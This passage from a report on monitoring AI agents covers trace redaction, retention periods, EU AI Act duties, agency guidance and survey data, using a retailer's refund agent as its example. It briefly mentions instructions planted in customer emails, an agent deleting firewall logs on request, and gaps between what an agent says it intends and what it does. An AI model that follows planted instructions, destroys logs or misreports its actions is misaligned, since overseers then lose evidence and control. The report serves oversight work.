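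Redaction often misses details it should remove. If each of the 20,000 daily emails contains three personal details and a program finds 98% of them, 1,200 details a day would still remain in the traces. Sensitive passages without a name or number are harder to find. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit stories.

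The retailer can keep some signals by replacing each detail with a code instead of deleting it. In the example of the 10,000 refunds, the monitor had to check whether the payout account had changed, which didn't require the account number. The check still works if the software always gives the same account the same code. But anyone who reads the traces can then follow one customer from run to run. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of an agent's activity can help to identify its user even when the identifier reveals nothing by itself.

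#### Metadata and early deletion

Storing only metadata protects customers better, since most of the personal data is in the text, but it leaves the amount the agent paid out of the trace.

The retailer can partly solve this problem by running its checks before it deletes the text. Its software could compare the refund with the order price during the run and store only "match" or "no match". The retailer can then answer only the questions it thought of in advance. If it discovers a new kind of planted instruction in October, it can't search September's emails for it because their text has been deleted.

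Deleting records early can also leave incidents undiscovered. OpenAI reviewed old runs and found that its agent had accessed Medicare files 43 to 54 days earlier. If it had deleted all its records after 30 days, it could not have reviewed those runs.

#### Aggregate analysis

Anthropic's Clio lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations. A model summarises the conversations, and software groups similar ones. Analysts see descriptions of the groups, and the system withholds groups that are too small.

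The minimum size protects individuals but hides rare events. Suppose the retailer used a similar tool and set the minimum at 100 customers. If the 10 harmful runs a day involved the same trick on different customers, they would form a visible group only on the tenth day. If the runs had nothing in common, they might never appear. The paper on Clio, which Rao and colleagues quote, calls this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. It also says that Clio can't definitively establish what a user intended, which seriously limits its use for finding fraud.

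Clio-style analysis would suit questions such as whether more customers are complaining about late parcels. For individual refunds, the retailer needs the full trace for a limited time. Eight weeks would cover the six weeks in which reversals arrive and leave two for investigation. The retailer could encrypt these traces, restrict them to a few employees and record who opens them. After that, it could keep the metadata and the results of its checks, plus the full traces of any runs still under investigation.

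### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. It divides the monitoring of these systems between the provider and the deployer.

| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The system records events automatically, and each company keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
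| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, report relevant information to the provider, and suspend use if the system may present a serious risk |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, which the deployer must inform immediately | Report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner in the gravest cases |

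Companies must report a death within ten days, and a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. These periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they shorten delays in reporting but not in detection. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the Act also requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems.

Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

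The Act's "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, which may or may not be the company that supplies the model. A bank that builds a credit agent on another company's model can be both provider and deployer, with a duty to monitor the system throughout its life but no access to the model's activations. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The bank would have to negotiate the details with its suppliers.

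Since August 2025, separate rules have required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

Refunds are not among the listed high-risk uses, so the retailer would probably have none of the duties in the table. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to the retailer if it has customers in the EU. It requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once the purpose has ended. A bank with a high-risk agent will have to satisfy both laws by keeping its logs for a minimum period but the personal data in them only as long as the GDPR allows. The easiest way may be to store the required events without the full text of every conversation.

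### What official and academic guidance recommends

Guidance written specifically for agents is more detailed than the law, but companies may ignore it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the five-country guidance on 1 May. Its co-authors include the US National Security Agency (NSA). They recommend that companies:

- monitor agents' internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, including tool calls, memory and reasoning;
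- flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does;
- compare agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitors;
- give agents no write access to their logs, and have a person approve any deletion.

The last recommendation matters because an agent can destroy evidence while following instructions. In a hypothetical scenario from the guidance, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

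A company that rents its model can follow only part of this advice, because it may receive just a summary of the model's reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also acknowledge that tools may act outside the boundary a company monitors, and that long, repetitive logs make useful signals hard to find. More broadly, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably rules out an agent that pays refunds and reads customers' addresses. In a follow-up of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended live monitoring and alerts, along with logs of both actions and outcomes. For the retailer, logging outcomes would mean also recording reversed refunds.

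The Berkeley profile, which the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2026, gives more weight to privacy. It recommends logging only the information that safety, security and accountability require, encrypting it, and setting maximum retention periods. It also recommends sending automatic alerts about malfunctions and near-misses, and reporting incidents to public databases. The profile is voluntary, although PPC Land writes that it "mandates" some of these measures.

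Its advice to log only what is necessary seems to conflict with the agencies' advice to monitor everything. A company can follow much of both by checking the full text during the run and storing only part of it, but the two still conflict if an investigator later needs the part that wasn't stored.

The profile also suggests triggers for human review, which Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* lists as the time an agent has worked unsupervised, the number of calls it has made to other software, and requests outside its scope. The article objects that an agent may make the important decisions before reaching such a threshold. The criticism is fair for the refund agent, which requests the payment on its third model call. A review after ten calls would catch a loop, but it would come too late to stop a wrong refund from being requested.

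Singapore's framework gives the most attention to relations between companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends introducing agents gradually, monitoring them continuously after deployment, and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. It acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It also tells companies to define the responsibilities of outside vendors. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* explains that they should do this through contracts covering security, performance and data protection. The retailer could use such a contract to require notice of model changes and access to the fraud agent's logs after an incident.

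MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's launch statement, describes the framework as guidance. These recommendations come from version 1.0 (January 2026), which IMDA has since replaced with version 1.5.

### How many organisations monitor their agents

In New Relic's 2026 survey of 2,575 people, 44% said their organisations monitored agentic systems. Under30CEO reports that the figure was 38% among the 278 respondents in financial services, and that 22% of financial firms ran agents with no monitoring. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits from a finding that too few companies have monitoring.

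The 38% and the 22% add up to 60%. If the remaining 40% of financial firms have no agents, more than a third of the firms with agents (22 out of 60) leave them unmonitored. That share could be different if some of the 40% have agents but don't know whether anyone monitors them. With 278 respondents, each percentage also has a sampling error of five or six points, so the gap between financial services and the wider group could be due to chance.

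Respondents expected rapid improvement, with 77% of the wider group and 75% of those in financial services expecting to monitor their agentic systems within a year. These figures reflect plans, and the published percentages don't show what respondents counted as monitoring. A company could answer yes whether it records only that its agent is running or compares every refund with the ledger.
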